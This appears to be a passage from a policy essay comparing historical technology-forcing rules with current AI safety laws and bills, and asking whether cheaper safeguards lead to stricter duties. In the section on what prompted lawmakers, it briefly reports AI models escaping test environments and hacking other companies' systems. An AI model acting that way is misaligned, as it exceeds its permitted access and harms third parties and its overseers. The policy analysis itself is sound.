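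Finally, lawmakers can pass a technology-forcing rule, which sets a target before anyone has an affordable way to meet it. Earlier research can still help them choose a target that companies might be able to reach, and judge whether a company is right when it says the target is impossible.

### Catalytic converters and scrubbers

In 1970, the US Congress required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. Carmakers said they could not meet the deadline, and in 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave them another year and set weaker limits in the meantime. Most new American cars had converters by the 1975 model year anyway, helped by a separate rule that made unleaded petrol widely available.

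The carmakers had understated what they could do, but they were partly right. The full limits for these two pollutants did not take effect until 1980 and 1981. Congress had limited the pollution without requiring a particular device, so Honda could meet the original 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter.

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's smoke, often by spraying the smoke with water and limestone. British engineers built scrubbers in the 1930s, but the United States had only a handful in 1971, when the EPA first limited sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired stations. Companies could meet that limit by burning low-sulphur coal. Under a 1979 rule, new stations had to remove 70–90% of the sulphur dioxide whatever coal they burned, which in practice meant installing a scrubber.

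*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) used patents, interviews and records of cost and performance to study what followed. It found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated invention more than public spending on research did. Many later improvements came from running the scrubbers that companies had installed to comply. *Learning curves for environmental technology* (Rubin, Taylor and colleagues, 2004) estimated that the cost of building a scrubber fell by about 11% each time total installed capacity doubled. At that rate, five doublings would cut the cost to about 56% of its starting level (0.89⁵).

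In both cases, the basic invention came before the requirement, but much of the engineering that made the method practical came after it. Requiring an AI safeguard may therefore help make it cheap, and governments that wait for the cost to fall first may delay that fall.

Price does not explain the 1979 rule very well either. Ackerman and Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states supported mandatory scrubbing because it protected them from competition from cleaner western coal, which was often a cheaper way to cut pollution.

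Technology-forcing is less reliable than it looks from these two cases. In 1990, California required large carmakers to make 2% of their 1998 sales in the state emission-free, but it dropped the early targets in 1996 because batteries were not ready. Pollution is also easier to regulate than AI would be, because an instrument in a chimney can measure sulphur dioxide, while nobody has an equivalent instrument for the harm that a classifier prevents.

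### What existing AI rules require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, is the clearest example of how cheaper safety methods could lead to a stricter legal duty. It requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Companies can choose the technique, but it has to be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, taking into account "the costs of implementation" and the state of the art. If researchers found a cheap watermark that survived heavy rewriting, a company with a weaker one would find it harder to argue that it had done enough, even with no change to the law.

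Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the models and test them with methods that reflect the state of the art, including red-teaming. It doesn't mention cost.

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The chapter gives examples of suitable safeguards, such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and training a model to refuse, but lets the developer choose among them. Its opening principles say that small companies may need simpler ways to comply, and that if a developer achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, others should consider adopting its method. This is the closest any of these texts comes to recognising research that lowers the alignment tax, but a principle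 binds a company less than a commitment would.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes both as imposing transparency and incident-reporting requirements. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists with the other two as a leading state law.

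These state laws could still put indirect pressure on developers to adopt a cheap safeguard. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how its plan takes account of national standards, international standards and industry best practice. If most companies used probes, a developer without them might have to explain why. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

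The federal government has relied on promises. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Most of this concerns process rather than outcomes, but the companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.

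The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will decide for itself whether to include cheap monitors in its January standards.

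| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it specifies | How cost enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | An outcome: detectable marking | Named in the text |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | A process, including red-teaming | Not mentioned; tests must reflect the state of the art |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 | A process, with techniques as examples | Efficiency and company size, in its principles |
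| California's SB 53 | In force | A process | Main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | A process | Main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Mostly a process | Not part of its four layers |

### The bills in Congress

Congress has passed none of the proposals before it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version introduced in July, centres on a cost-benefit test. A developer would have to reduce catastrophic risk until the expected benefits of its model outweigh the risk that remains. The test compares that risk with the benefits of the whole model, not with the price of a safeguard.

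Suppose the model in the earlier example brings $200 million in benefits a year and carries the same one-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion disaster. Its benefits are 40 times the expected harm of $5 million, so it passes the test without a safeguard. Read literally, the test would not require the $1 million safeguard even though it would prevent all of that expected harm. Regulators could set stricter minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, but under the definition itself, a lower price is not a reason to require a safeguard.

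Research could also influence the July bill through the private organisations that the Commerce Department would license to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. Each organisation would propose its own methods and explain how it would keep them up to date, and it would lose its licence if technology made those methods obsolete. A better test could therefore replace a worse one without a vote in Congress.

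The July bill also applies proportionality in tiers:

| Size over the previous three years | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also have a licensed organisation judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

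King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a start-up could spend far more than $10 billion and still escape the top tier if it has no revenue yet. He also criticises the rule that only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations count as frontier models, because officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for training by two-thirds, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ and fall outside the law, though it would be just as dangerous.

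Falling costs can make a fine more effective. The July bill's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, according to the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. A law with this penalty might require a classifier on inference that costs a company $4 billion a year. If the classifier added 24% to that cost, it would cost $2.6 million a day, and the company would save money by paying the fine for a single continuing violation. If it added 1%, it would cost about $110,000 a day, or about one-ninth of the fine.

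Representative Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other bills have joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would let the government set safety standards, place its own evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

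The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could encourage developers to adopt cheap safeguards without requiring a particular method. If developers had to pay for the harm it covers however careful they had been, they would have a reason to buy any safeguard that cost less than the damage it prevented. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper in 12 months, so a standard based on today's prices could be out of date before it took effect.

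An older bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have the Energy Department red-team advanced models with attacks at least as strong as those it expects from real attackers. Like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the bill specifies how to test a model but not which safeguard the model should have.

### Did a fall in cost come first?

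None of these rules clearly followed a documented fall in the cost of a safeguard. Text watermarks come closest. OpenAI had a working watermark by about August 2023, and the EU adopted its AI Act the following year. But watermarks had never taken much computing, so there was no fall in cost to prompt the rule. Article 50 of the Act helps with a different problem, the risk that a company that marks its text will lose users to one that doesn't, because it applies to every company that offers a text-generating system in Europe.

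Lawmakers have mostly pointed to incidents. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July, Representative Houchin cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan). Representative Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, also mentioned models that escape and hack other companies (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In September, two senators from opposing parties pressed for a vote on their own bill amid what Solender calls a panic (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The accord's promise about hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

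The government can also demand a fix without passing a law or publicly weighing what the fix would cost, as it did with Fable 5 in June. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reports that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using unspecified criteria.

Political opposition can also block a requirement that adds little overhead. Mascellino reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Lower overhead is unlikely to persuade someone who objects to regulation in principle, and it may not persuade the companies either. Anthropic has the best-documented low-overhead safeguard, yet it circulated a draft bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER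 Act.

Some other proposals depend on methods that do not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this to be true of the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits. Auditors are scarce too. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government will have to check companies itself at first, because there is no independent private market for such work. This would take money, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, had a budget of only $15 million a year when the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act proposed raising it to $100 million.

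### Should a law name the method?

If the law requires a particular method, such as a classifier, an inspector can quickly see whether a company uses it, and every competitor has to pay for it. Regulators often depend on companies to estimate what a rule would cost, as they did with carmakers, and published costs make those estimates harder to exaggerate. Now that Anthropic has reported an overhead of about 1%, a rival of similar size would struggle to argue that it can't afford classifiers for weapons. A small company could still reasonably object that it has no engineers to install one.

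The main danger is that the law keeps requiring an old design. Suppose Congress had passed a law in January 2025 that required one classifier for prompts and a separate one for answers, as in Anthropic's first system. Companies would have broken the law by switching to the cheaper versions that read both together. A method named in the law can also stop providing protection while companies keep using it to comply.

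King opposes writing today's technical standards into law for this reason, and prefers to let licensed private organisations judge each company's safeguards. Developers would choose and pay these organisations, which King expects to compete on competence, speed and price. The organisations might also compete by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency if the Commerce Department can tell a lenient assessment from a good one.

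An outcome rule lets companies find the cheapest way to comply, as Honda did. For AI, the outcome is hard to measure, because confirming that attacks almost never succeed takes a huge number of attempts.

Process rules are the easiest to pass and the least demanding, since a company can follow its own plan and still be unsafe. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations asked for binding government standards, arguing that companies cannot be trusted to write the rules for their own products.

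A law could combine these approaches by requiring an outcome and publishing a list of tested methods that regulators will accept as meeting it. A small company could install a listed method, while a company with its own researchers could use something cheaper if it proved that its method protected as well. Regulators would have to remove a method from the list once attackers learned to beat it, and companies that had just paid to install it would probably object.
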